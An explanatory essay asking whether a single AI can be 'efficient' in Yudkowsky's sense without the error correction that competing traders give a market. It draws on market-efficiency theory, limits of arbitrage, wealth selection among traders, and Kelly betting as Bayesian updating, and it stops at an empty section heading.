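# Can a single AI be efficient without the error correction that competing traders give a market?

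## What it means to call an AI efficient, and why the market comparison is in doubt

In discussions of advanced AI, an "efficient" agent is one whose mistakes an observer can't predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, took the word from financial economics, where it describes markets whose price changes almost nobody can forecast. People often reason about future AI by predicting what it will believe or do. If the AI is efficient, these predictions fail whenever the predicted belief or action is a mistake the speaker can already spot.

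The market comparison makes it seem more obvious than it is that a single AI could be efficient. One trained system has no equivalent of the many traders in a market who make money by correcting one another.

### Relative to whom?

Yudkowsky's definition appears in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that carried much of his writing on AI alignment. An agent is efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". The same agent can therefore be efficient relative to a schoolchild but not a specialist, or in chess but not in cooking. Arbital uses "efficient" without qualifiers only for an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain.

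The epistemic form of the definition concerns estimates. Suppose a superintelligence estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. It will get the number wrong, because nobody can weigh a star to the last atom. But if you had a reason to think its answer would be 10% too high, the superintelligence could have thought of that reason too and corrected the figure before answering. So you should expect an error, but not in any particular direction. If the estimate is *e* and the true value is *x*, your expectation of *x* − *e*, given everything you know, is zero.

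Efficiency can also apply to plans. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, the online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. Carlsen is efficient relative to nearly every human player, but not relative to the chess program Stockfish. He may well play a losing move against Stockfish, but you shouldn't expect to find a better one unaided.

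### The market version

Economists call their version the *efficient market hypothesis*. Eugene Fama, in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), called a market efficient when its prices always "fully reflect" available information. If public evidence shows that a share is worth more than its price, traders buy it until the price rises to match, so tomorrow's price change depends on news that nobody has yet. An efficient market is hard to exploit, but its prices can still turn out to be wrong. In Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, the finance economist John Cochrane explains that an efficient market can crash, as long as nobody could have predicted the crash. He attributes this efficiency to competition, fairly free entry and cheap information.

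In a sequel also called *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) acknowledges that the strict version of the hypothesis is false because research and trading cost money. He prefers a weaker version that he considers economically sensible, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earned.

Professional investors still find the weaker version hard to beat. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026) report in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* that 67% of actively managed funds holding large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. This evidence is rough because fees alone would put a typical fund below its index, and because the report comes from the company that publishes the index. The share also varies a good deal between markets, with only 38% of emerging-markets funds trailing their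 index in the same six months.

Arbital's claim covers short-term prices in heavily traded markets, where nobody can reliably predict 10% moves in S&P 500 companies a month ahead. Fama cites estimates that the predictable part of returns is small from day to day or month to month but reaches 40% of the variance over two to ten years. This might mean that investors make slow, foreseeable mistakes, or that they rationally demand higher returns in some years than in others. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem. Any test of efficiency also tests a model of what the right price would have been, so when the test fails, nobody can be sure whether the market was inefficient or the model was wrong.

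The question "relative to whom?" also applies in finance theory. *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (2025) draws on a 2012 definition by Jarrow and Larsson to treat efficiency as a property that can hold or fail for an individual trader as well as for a whole market. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests "relative efficiency" as the general term, and says "inexploitable prices" would have been a better term for economists to settle on originally.

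### What the presumption licenses

If you grant that an AI is efficient relative to you, then when your analysis disagrees with its answer, you doubt your own analysis by default. We can call this the *presumption of efficiency*. For example, when Carlsen makes a chess move that looks bad, a sensible amateur looks at the board again to see what they missed. But this presumption only makes sense when the gap in skill is large. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an opponent who is only moderately better than you will usually win, but will still sometimes make blunders that you correctly recognize.

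For AI, the presumption is mostly useful for rejecting predictions. Arbital gives the example of a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow a plan yielding a million paperclips, and you can think of a plan yielding two million. You can conclude that it won't follow the million-paperclip plan, or that if it does, your plan had a flaw you missed or the other plan was better than it looked. It may not follow your plan either, because it may have found one better than both.

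That inference is useful but fairly narrow. It gives no assurance that any particular answer is true or that the AI's goals are good. It also does harm if the AI isn't efficient relative to the person using the inference. If you know that a system's estimates run 10% high and you defer to them anyway, you accept an error you could have corrected.

### Why firms don't qualify

Yudkowsky refuses to extend the presumption to corporations, and the reason makes trouble for the market comparison. A company's share price often rises just after it fires its chief executive, or drops a policy that many investors had known for years to be a mistake. Those investors, Arbital explains, couldn't make a profit by correcting the error, so the error lasted. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* sharpens the contrast: the stock prices of large corporations are efficient, and the corporations themselves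 are not. An investor who thinks the price is wrong can trade until it moves. If what's wrong is the strategy, selling the shares just lowers the price to allow for the bad strategy, which carries on as before. (An investor could buy control of the company and change course, but that is slow and very expensive.)

The complaint about firms also applies to a lone AI, because nothing outside it forces its errors out. Suppose an AI forecasts wheat harvests, and an agronomist notices that its forecasts run 10% high after wet springs. The agronomist can complain to the developer or quietly use a better number, but can't bet against the AI in a way that moves its forecast. The bias stays until the developer fixes it or the system catches it.

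In a liquid market, a price that nobody can exploit is nearly the same as a price whose errors nobody can predict, because traders can make money from a predictable error. This equivalence doesn't hold outside markets. If nobody can bet against an AI, traders can't exploit it, but it might still make errors that a bright teenager could predict. For a lone AI, then, efficiency has to mean that its errors are unpredictable, and something other than profit has to make them so.

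Yudkowsky suggests that cognitive power could replace the error correction that traders provide. Any thought process that lets a human foresee the superintelligence's overestimate should also be available to the superintelligence, which can then correct itself. This is plausible, but the AI must be capable of having the thought. Arbital accepts this condition, because humans would sometimes out-predict the AI if they could entertain useful ideas about the world that it could not. In machine learning terms, the AI's *hypothesis class*, the set of models or strategies it can consider, has to cover whatever its human observers might come up with. The AI must also use the thought when it is relevant.

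Firms often fail at that last step. The companion article describes them as "usually strategically dumber than their smartest employee". So an employee often already has the right idea, but the firm doesn't apply it and makes the wrong decision.

The same article gives reasons to think an AI would do better. A firm's employees have to explain things to one another in words, while an AI could run as one very large brain with high internal bandwidth and improve its own algorithms. Even if an AI wastes less of what it knows than Microsoft does, I don't see how to conclude, without further argument or evidence of how real systems behave, that it makes no error a human could predict.

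Yudkowsky offers markets as the main example of what efficiency looks like from outside, so it would be unfair to read the comparison as a theory of how an AI becomes efficient. But the good record of markets is then no evidence that a single AI would do as well, because that record depends on competing traders correcting each other's errors, a mechanism that a single AI lacks. For strategy, there isn't even a market example. By Arbital's own account, nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a liquid market and have it design a thorium nuclear plant that no human proposal could beat. Chess programs are a closer precedent, since each is a single system that nobody trades against, though chess has fixed rules and every game ends with an undisputed result.

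### Does anything depend on so strong a property?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, commented under Arbital's definition that he had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on epistemic efficiency. Efficiency relative to humans means, roughly, being smarter than humans in every way, whereas people usually worry about systems that are smarter in some ways. Christiano saw no qualitative change in the safety problem, or in economic value, when a system goes from being smarter in some ways to being smarter in every way, although it does become harder for humans to do anything useful. He was willing to start from a much weaker assumption, something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

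Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is extremely plausible given enough raw cognitive power, and that it has understandable precedents in market prices and game-playing. The concept also gives a short answer to anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will do something a human could improve on, and it helps distinguish important superintelligences from weaker things such as corporations. But he granted that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion requires.

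Christiano seems right that an AI could be very valuable, or very dangerous, while making some mistakes that anyone could predict. The presumption of efficiency matters in a smaller set of arguments, mostly those that dismiss a plan for outsmarting an AI. Even there, the AI may not need to be fully efficient. *If Anyone Builds It* criticizes plans for outsmarting a superintelligence that even a human adversary would see coming, and to defeat plans that weak, the AI only needs to be efficient relative to the people who made them.

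A chess program can beat everyone and still have a weakness that somebody can predict. According to the article above Yudkowsky's reply, even when chess programs were far stronger than any human, their apparent mistakes could still be real ones, and only an ordinary player should treat the programs as efficient. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far in one line of his reply, where he says that an AI that isn't efficient at chess must not be able to play superhuman chess.

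### Keeping score

Finding such weaknesses in a forecaster requires a record of its forecasts and a way to grade them. The *Brier score* is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of rain scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. A forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25.

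*Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. With natural logarithms, the same 80% forecast scores about 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it doesn't. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. A 99% forecast that fails gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log loss of 4.61, on a scale with no upper limit.

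A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. Out of 100 days with a 70% forecast of rain, about 70 should be wet. If a long record shows that only 60% of such days are wet, anyone who has seen the record can improve the next 70% forecast by lowering it to 60%, so the forecaster isn't efficient relative to that person.

Good calibration doesn't establish efficiency, however. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. But a neighbour with a barometer knows that the pressure is falling on half the days, and that it rains on 50% of those days and 10% of the rest. Each morning the neighbour can tell whether the forecast is 20 points too low or too high. The neighbour's Brier score averages 0.17, against 0.21 for the forecaster.

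All of this depends on *ground truth*, a check on correctness that doesn't rely on the system's own judgment. Resolved events and machine-checked proofs both count. If a model gives 418 as the product of 17 and 24 and then marks its own answer correct, that mark doesn't count as ground truth. Working out the multiplication provides the check and shows that the answer is 408.

### Three questions

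The doubt about the market comparison breaks into three questions, and an answer to one doesn't settle the others.

1. **Can a lone system be efficient?** Cognitive power would have to do inside one learner what profit and loss do among many traders, and do it relative to capable people across a domain wide enough to matter.
2. **Could anyone know it?** An observer who finds no predictable errors may be facing an efficient system, or may not have looked hard enough. Fama's joint-hypothesis problem returns wherever ground truth is missing, because the observer then needs a separate standard for the right answer. There is a circularity to avoid as well: anyone who adopts the presumption too early will explain away the very disagreements that should count against it.
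3. **What could replace competition?** If cognitive power turns out not to be enough, somebody has to find the errors and something has to make the corrections stick, without a price for outsiders to trade against.

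## How a market finds and removes errors

A market removes an error in four steps. First, somebody notices that a price is wrong. Second, they can make money by acting on it, so they have a reason to trade. Third, their trade pushes the price towards the right value. Fourth, when events later show who was right, people who traded well have more money to trade with, and people who traded badly have less. Each step can fail separately, and a lone AI might reproduce some of them without the others.

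### One mispriced contract

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain bill becomes law and nothing if it doesn't. The contract trades at $0.50, but the true chance that the bill becomes law is 60%. A trader who knows this and buys a contract has a 60% chance of gaining $0.50 and a 40% chance of losing $0.50, so the expected profit is 0.6 × 0.50 − 0.4 × 0.50 = $0.10 per contract.

Buying closes the gap because each purchase uses up the cheapest offers. Suppose other people are offering 1,000 shares at $0.50, another 1,000 at $0.51, and so on. The trader buys everything up to $0.59, which comes to 10,000 shares for $5,450. On average those shares will pay out $6,000, so the expected profit is $550. The next share costs $0.60 and offers no expected profit, so the trader stops, and the price now matches the true chance.

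An *arbitrageur* here is anyone who profits by acting on another's error and so pushes the price towards its right value, though textbooks often keep the word for people who buy and sell the same thing at two different prices. The arbitrageur in this example didn't have to persuade anyone or hold any office. Ground truth matters because it eventually settles the bets, but the price reached 0.60 well before the vote on the bill.

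In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes heavily traded stocks as the place where civilization is best at finding and removing errors. Someone who spots a 1% systematic error can earn a billion dollars from a trade that also removes the error. Firms spend millions recruiting people with physics doctorates to look for such errors, the results come back quickly, and thousands of people can act with "no central veto". Yudkowsky limits the claim to short-term prices of stocks relative to other stocks. It is much less obvious that stocks in general are sensibly priced relative to bonds, partly because employers usually grade stock traders against the stock market, so few traders earn anything by getting that comparison right.

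### What it costs to look

The $550 profit assumed that the trader already knew the true chance. Suppose learning it costs $200 in research, perhaps a week of calls to legislators' staff. At a price of $0.50, the research pays for itself. But at $0.55, buying the shares offered below $0.60 would earn only $150 in profit, so nobody would have a reason to do the research. A five-cent error can therefore last even when all traders act sensibly.

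Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) model this problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. Any trader can pay a fixed cost to observe one part of a risky asset's return, but nobody can observe the rest in advance. Traders who don't pay can still infer some of what the payers know from the price. They can't infer all of it because the asset's supply also varies at random, so a high price could result from either good news or low supply. Traders keep buying the information until those who pay are no better off, after its cost, than those who don't. The price then reflects some of the costly information, but not all of it.

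Without the random supply, the model has no equilibrium. The price would reveal everything the informed traders know, so each of them could save the fee and learn the same information from the price. But if they all did that, the price would contain no information, and someone could profit by buying information again. A perfectly efficient price would therefore remove the reward for buying the information that makes it efficient, which is a good reason to prefer the weaker version of efficiency that Fama settled on in 1991.

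In this model, adding random noise leaves prices as informative as before. The noise obscures the information in prices, but it also makes private information more profitable, so more traders buy it, and the two effects cancel exactly. Prices become more informative when information is cheaper or better, or when traders are more willing to take risks. Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results only for normally distributed returns and a particular attitude to risk, and offered the general versions as conjectures. The basic conflict between spreading information and paying for it doesn't seem to depend on those details.

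The cost of research also affects which traders do it. A trader with $100 to invest won't spend $200 on research. Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, uses this to explain why prediction markets forecast well. Wealthier traders gain more from good information, so they tend to have better forecasts. Their larger trades also move the price more, so a few of these traders may be enough to bring it closer to the truth.

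### When the arbitrageur runs out of money

An arbitrageur can be right about a price and still lose money if the error grows before the market corrects it. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, give a simplified example with two identical contracts for German bonds, one selling for 240,000 marks in London and the other for 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges as security. If the prices meet, the profit is 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there demands another 5,000 marks at once. An arbitrageur who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss, even though the prices will eventually meet.

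Most arbitrageurs also work with other people's money. Their investors can see a loss but often can't tell whether it came from a bad strategy or from a good one that hasn't paid off yet. So they may withdraw their money just as the opportunity improves.

In Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example, an asset is worth 1, but pessimistic traders would push its price down to 0.70. Arbitrageurs with funds of 0.20 invest all of it and lift the price to 0.90. Then the pessimism deepens. If the arbitrageurs still had 0.20 to invest, the price would be 0.80. Instead, losses and withdrawals cut their funds to about 0.164, and the price falls to about 0.764. The arbitrageurs sell some of the asset at that price, even though it is certain to gain 31%.

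Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that arbitrage could destabilize prices only if arbitrageurs lost money on average, which he thought implausible. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, arbitrageurs make money on average and usually push prices the right way, but they correct prices least effectively when prices are furthest from fundamental value. Shleifer and Vishny accept that this effect is weaker when investors can't withdraw their money quickly, or when someone with fresh funds understands the market well enough to step in. They still expect it to matter in extreme conditions, when most of the specialists have already committed their money.

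### Who ends up with the money

So far, each trader's wealth has been taken as given. In *selection by losses*, traders with worse beliefs lose wealth, and with it their influence on the price. Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) traces the idea to arguments about firms. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive by making profits, whether through careful reasoning or luck. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists could therefore treat firms as if they maximized profit, since firms that didn't would tend to disappear. Paul Cootner applied the argument to stock prices in 1964, reasoning that people who forecast better than average would grow richer, so their forecasts would have more influence on prices and bring them closer to the true value.

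*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows how this could happen with an example, adapted here to the contract from earlier. Ann believes the chance of Yes is 60%, and Bob believes it is 40%. They bet on a long series of such contracts, each of which really has a 60% chance of paying out. They start with equal wealth, and each divides their money between Yes and No in proportion to their beliefs. The price is then the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, which is 0.50 at first.

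If the first result is Yes, Ann's wealth grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and Bob's shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Ann now has 60% of the money, and the price rises to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the result is No, Bob has 60% of the money and the price falls to 0.48. So one round tells you very little, and 40% of the time it gives money to the wrong person. But after 100 rounds with 60 Yes results, Ann has about 3,300 times as much money as Bob, and the price is within a hundredth of a cent of 0.60. (The wealth shares follow the same arithmetic as a Bayesian reasoner's confidence in two rival hypotheses.)

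In general, if all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with all the wealth. The relevant measure is the Kullback-Leibler distance, which adds up *p* × log(*p*/*b*) over the possible results, where *p* is the true chance of a result and *b* is the chance the trader gives it. Ann's distance is zero. Bob's is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6), or about 0.08 with natural logarithms, which is also how much worse his log loss is, on average, than that of a forecaster who knows the true chances.

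Ann and Bob follow a fixed betting rule, so the example leaves open what happens when traders choose how much to save and how much risk to take. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) describes earlier work by Blume and Easley, who found that among traders who all save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with everything. But if nobody follows that rule, the winners need not be the people who predict best. Sandroni then showed that if traders are equally patient and some of them predict correctly, only traders who predict correctly survive.

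Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the economies they study, a trader's survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on appetite for risk.

These theorems need some strong conditions, including equal patience, because a trader who saves more can make up for worse beliefs. *The Market Organism* combines saving and accuracy in a survival index, which is the logarithm of the fraction of wealth a trader saves each round minus the distance of their beliefs from the truth. Suppose Ann spends 12% of her wealth each round and Bob spends 2%. Ann's index is log 0.88, or about −0.13, and Bob's is log 0.98 − 0.08, or about −0.10. Bob's index is higher, so he ends up with the money, and the price settles at his mistaken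 belief of 0.40.

Markets must also be *complete*, which means that people can bet on every possible outcome at every date. Blume and Easley found cases in incomplete markets where traders with wrong beliefs win. In one of them, optimists overpay for an asset and save heavily to buy it. Traders with correct beliefs see the high price and sensibly spend more of their money now instead of investing it, so their wealth shrinks until they no longer affect prices. The theorems also assume that the economy's total wealth stays within fixed limits.

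Even when all the conditions hold, selection only finds the most accurate of the traders present. If one trader believes 40% and another 55%, and the truth is 60%, the price settles at 0.55. Selection can also lose the benefit of averaging. Suppose the true chance is 50%, while Ann still believes 60% and Bob 40%. With equal wealth, their errors cancel and the price is exactly right. But chance keeps moving money between them, so the price never settles and instead wanders between about 0.40 and 0.60. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* tries to solve this problem with traders whose beliefs partly follow the market consensus.

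A trader with very little money can also move a price. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, showed that traders on their way to losing everything can still affect prices a great deal. The paper's 2004 draft opens with an example. A stock will pay a dividend between 0 and 1, and it trades at half the price of a safe bond that pays 1. A new trader arrives with almost no money and spends most of it on claims that pay out when the dividend is close to zero. This leaves the other traders with next to nothing in those outcomes, so they will pay a lot for anything that pays out there. The bond still pays 1 in those outcomes while the stock pays almost nothing, so the stock's price falls to about a quarter of the bond's.

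The example is artificial, but in the full model, traders who are merely too pessimistic also have a lasting effect. Over a long period, they probably hold a negligible share of the wealth but still have a large effect on the stock price. In later work, Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that a trader's effect on prices depends on how much their share of consumption fluctuates, not on its size. So prices may still contain some of the worst forecasters' errors even after those traders have lost nearly all their money.

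### Where new ideas come from

If everyone in the market believes an event has a 50% chance when the true chance is 60%, the price stays at 0.50. The traders don't bet against each other, so none of them loses money to another, and selection can't correct the error. The same is true of any error that all the traders share, however large it is and however many traders there are.

Alchian saw this limit in firms. Success depends on doing better than your actual competitors, so "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". To fix a shared error, a market needs somebody who doesn't share it. *Free entry* means that anyone with a new idea may join and bet on it without permission. It adds ideas to the market, while selection chooses among those already there.

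Selection may even increase a market's need for new traders. Blume and Easley found that among Bayesian traders who could all eventually learn the truth, markets favour those with less to learn, because they learn faster. If the world then changes in a way those traders never considered, the traders who had considered more possibilities may already have lost their money.

A newcomer with little money corrects the price slowly. Suppose everyone believes the chance is 50%, and someone who knows it is 60% joins with 1% of the total wealth. If the newcomer bets as Ann does, the price moves by only a tenth of a cent, and the newcomer needs about 230 rounds of betting, on average, to hold half the money. A newcomer who can borrow, or persuade investors to help, moves the price much faster but then faces the problem that Shleifer and Vishny describe.

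Markets can do some things well without clever traders. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) recounts experiments in which very simple computer programs replaced student traders. Six sellers asked for random prices between their cost and $200, and six buyers bid random amounts between zero and what the item was worth to them. The programs had no memory and didn't learn, and their only rule was that they couldn't offer a trade that would lose them money. They still captured about 99% of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same as the students.

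That kind of efficiency means getting goods from the sellers who can supply them cheaply to the buyers who value them most. The experimenters gave each program its own cost or value, so there was no unknown fact about the world to discover. Good trading rules can therefore allocate goods efficiently even if they can't be used to predict whether a bill will pass.

### Houses and the Bank of Japan

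Yudkowsky uses housing to show what happens when people can notice an error but can't bet against it. If a stock looks too expensive, a trader can *sell it short*, which means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back later for less. Nobody can do this with a particular house. A town might have 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who are sure that prices can only rise, while another 10,000 professional investors expect the local oil business to collapse and prices to fall. The investors can refuse to buy, but they have nothing to sell, so the optimists bid against each other and prices climb.

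The errors that last in this market are mostly houses priced too high. If a house is clearly too cheap, any of the investors can buy it and make a profit, so few bargains remain. Anyone who understands the oil business can predict that the overpriced houses will fall in price, but they can't make money from this unless they already own a house to sell.

Fees and betting limits can also keep traders from correcting a price. During the 2016 presidential election, Hillary Clinton's implied chance of winning was 60% on the prediction market PredictIt and 80% on the larger Betfair. In principle, a trader could have bought Clinton on PredictIt for 60 cents and Trump on Betfair for 20 cents, then collected $1 whichever of them won. But Americans couldn't use Betfair, and PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and limited each bet to $850. Yudkowsky estimated that buying Clinton on PredictIt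 would yield an expected profit of little more than $30 after tax, and the gap stayed open.

Nobody could trade against the Bank of Japan's error. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky argues that the bank spent years creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars in lost growth, and that anyone reading the right economists could see it. Share prices already allowed for the bad policy, as they do for a badly run company, and selling shares wouldn't have changed it. Only the bank's governors could change it, and they earned no bonus if the economy grew.

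The policy changed in 2013, after a new prime minister had campaigned on the issue and the bank had a new governor. Yudkowsky took the results as confirmation, reporting that real growth reached 2.3% after a period of falling output. Barnett (2023) checked this against official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* and found that output had not been falling before 2013, apart from during the global recession. Output grew by about 2.0% in 2013, with no clear change in the trend, and inflation did not rise lastingly towards the bank's 2% target until 2022.

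Barnett doesn't conclude that the old policy was right, and the incentive argument still holds after the correction, because its claim is only that a mistake at the bank *could* last. But the case is no longer an example of an outsider beating the experts. Nobody can rerun Japan's economy with the other policy, so even a change of policy didn't settle who had been right. Ann and Bob get a clear result every round, and one of them loses money each time, but neither the bank nor its critics faced such a clear result or a similar loss.

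### A checklist for a lone AI

A single AI is in much the same position as the Bank of Japan, so something other than competing traders would have to find and remove its errors.

A predictable error can persist if detection, reward or correction is missing. Selection and entry act more slowly, by changing who has influence and which ideas are available to find the next error. An AI may not need anything like a profit motive, because its developers can have it check its work. But checking takes computing power and staff time, so somebody still has to decide which errors are worth looking for.

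| Function | How a market does it | What to ask about a lone AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Many people with different information and methods look for wrong prices. | What looks for errors, and can it find the ones that a capable human would notice? |
| Reward | Profit pays for the search. | What makes the search worth its cost, and which errors does nobody have a reason to look for? |
| Correction | Acting on the error moves the price. | When someone or something finds an error, does the next answer change? Does this still work when the error is large? |
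| Selection | Traders with worse beliefs lose money and influence. | Once ground truth arrives, do the methods that did badly count for less in later answers? |
| Entry | Anyone with a new idea can join and bet on it. | How does an idea from outside the system's hypothesis class get in, and who can keep it out? |

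## One learner as a market of hypotheses

A single learner can copy selection by losses more exactly than any other part of a market. Ann and Bob each split their money between Yes and No in proportion to their beliefs, and over time the results moved money towards the better forecaster. If every trader bets this way, the market's prices equal the forecasts of one person who weighs the same beliefs by Bayes' rule.

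### From bets to Bayes' rule

Ann and Bob were following the *Kelly rule*, which is to stake whatever amount maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Betting everything on the favourable side would give the highest expected profit in each round, but a single loss would ruin the gambler. Over a long enough series of bets, someone who follows the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up richer than an otherwise identical gambler who doesn't.

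Take the $1 contract again, and suppose that Yes costs *q* and No costs 1 − *q*. A trader with wealth *w* believes the chance of Yes is *p*, and puts a fraction *x* of the money on Yes and the rest on No. The trader ends up with *wx*/*q* after a Yes and *w*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *q*) after a No. The expected logarithm of wealth is then *p* log *x* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *x*), plus terms that don't depend on *x*, and it is highest when *x* = *p*. So the trader stakes *pw* on Yes, whatever the price. (Buying both contracts isn't as wasteful as it looks, because a Yes and a No together always pay $1, so a pair is as good as cash.)

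To find the price, suppose the traders own $1 between them and nobody takes a fee. If Yes happens, the whole dollar goes to the holders of Yes contracts, so they must hold exactly one contract in total. Its price is the total staked on Yes, which is the sum of *w* × *p* over all traders. The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by wealth.

After a Yes, each trader's share of the wealth becomes *w* × *p*/*q*. After a No, it becomes *w* × (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). Bayes' rule updates confidence in a hypothesis the same way. It multiplies the old confidence by the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened, then divides by the overall probability of what happened. A trader's starting wealth corresponds to the prior, which is a reasoner's confidence in a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford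 and Pennock (2012) derive this identity for traders who take the price as given and don't try to learn from it. Blume and Easley reach the same result in a similar model and conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner".

Suppose Ann still believes the chance of Yes is 60%, while Carl believes 50% and Dina 80%. Each starts with a third of the money. The first result is Yes and the second is No.

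| | Belief in Yes | Share at the start | Share after Yes | Share after Yes, then No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 0.5 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 38.5% |
| Ann | 0.6 | 33.3% | 31.6% | 36.9% |
| Dina | 0.8 | 33.3% | 42.1% | 24.6% |
| **Price of Yes in the next round** | | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.611 |

The Yes result multiplies Dina's share by 0.8/0.633, or about 1.26, and the price rises because her belief now counts for more. The No result then multiplies her share by 0.2/0.342, or about 0.58, and the price falls. The price changes both times even though none of the three traders has changed their mind.

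Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a larger market of 100 traders who started with equal wealth. Each trader had a fixed belief about the chance of Yes, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The price closely followed the fraction of Yes results so far. After 10 Yes results in 15 rounds, the richest traders were those who believed the chance was about two thirds. The distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the probabilities Bayes' rule gives someone who starts out considering every chance equally likely.

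The match depends on the betting rule. Cautious gamblers often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, which is equivalent to staking the full Kelly amount on a belief between their own and the market's. When all 100 traders staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed volatile, and recent results affected it more than old ones.

### How far behind the best trader?

The same arithmetic limits how badly the market can do. Each round multiplies Carl's share by the probability he gave to the result, divided by the probability the price gave to it. Taking logarithms turns these probabilities into log losses, so over any number of rounds:

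log(Carl's final share / Carl's starting share) = the price's total log loss − Carl's total log loss

Carl's final share of the money is at most 1, so the price's total log loss is at most Carl's plus log(1/his starting share). The same holds for every other trader, including whichever one turns out to be best.

*Regret* is how much worse a learner has done in total than the best member of a comparison set. In the example, the price has a total log loss of 1.53 after two rounds, and Carl has the lowest of the three traders at 1.39. The regret is 0.14, and it can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10, however long the traders keep betting. Over a thousand rounds, the average regret is therefore at most about 0.001 per round.

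The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by somebody who wants the market to fail, so it doesn't require the event to have a fixed true chance. It also grows slowly as traders are added. With a million equally wealthy traders, the maximum regret is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, and doubling their number adds only 0.69. A single learner could therefore consider a very long list of hypotheses without losing much accuracy, but it would have to compute a forecast from each of them.

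The bound only compares the price with a single trader over the whole record. Suppose Carl forecasts budget bills well and Dina forecasts treaties well. The bound doesn't guarantee that the price will do as well as someone who follows Carl on budget bills and Dina on treaties, unless the market also includes a trader who does this.

Bayes' rule is one case of a more general method. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) describes how researchers in machine learning, optimization and game theory kept rediscovering it. A learner gives each of several experts a weight and, whenever an expert does badly, multiplies its weight by a factor below 1. One version uses the factor e^(−*η* × loss), where *η* is a learning rate. If the loss is log loss and *η* is 1, this factor is the probability that the expert gave to the result, as in Bayes' rule.

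The method also works when the experts only say Yes or No. Suppose a learner follows one of three experts each day, picked at random in proportion to their weights, and the best expert makes 100 mistakes in total. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner will make at most about 121 mistakes on average, by Arora and colleagues' theorem.

### One owner is enough

Suppose one person holds Carl's, Ann's and Dina's beliefs as three hypotheses and gives each a third of their confidence. After the same results, this person forecasts 0.633, then 0.658, then 0.611, exactly as the market did. So the number of people holding the hypotheses doesn't matter, as long as there are several hypotheses and the ones that forecast better gain influence as results arrive.

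A single owner even avoids some of the market's problems. In the survival theorems, a frugal trader with worse beliefs could outlast Ann because she spent too much. A hypothesis doesn't spend anything, so its weight depends only on its starting weight and its forecasts. Investors also can't withdraw money from it after a bad month, as they can from Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs.

Separate owners matter for how beliefs are formed, which the identity takes as given. Carl, Ann and Dina arrive with their beliefs already formed, and the model leaves out who did the research and who thought of asking for another opinion. In a real market, the hope of profit motivates that work. A lone learner that starts with the same three beliefs will match the market only until someone with a fourth belief joins the market.

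### Errors that every hypothesis shares

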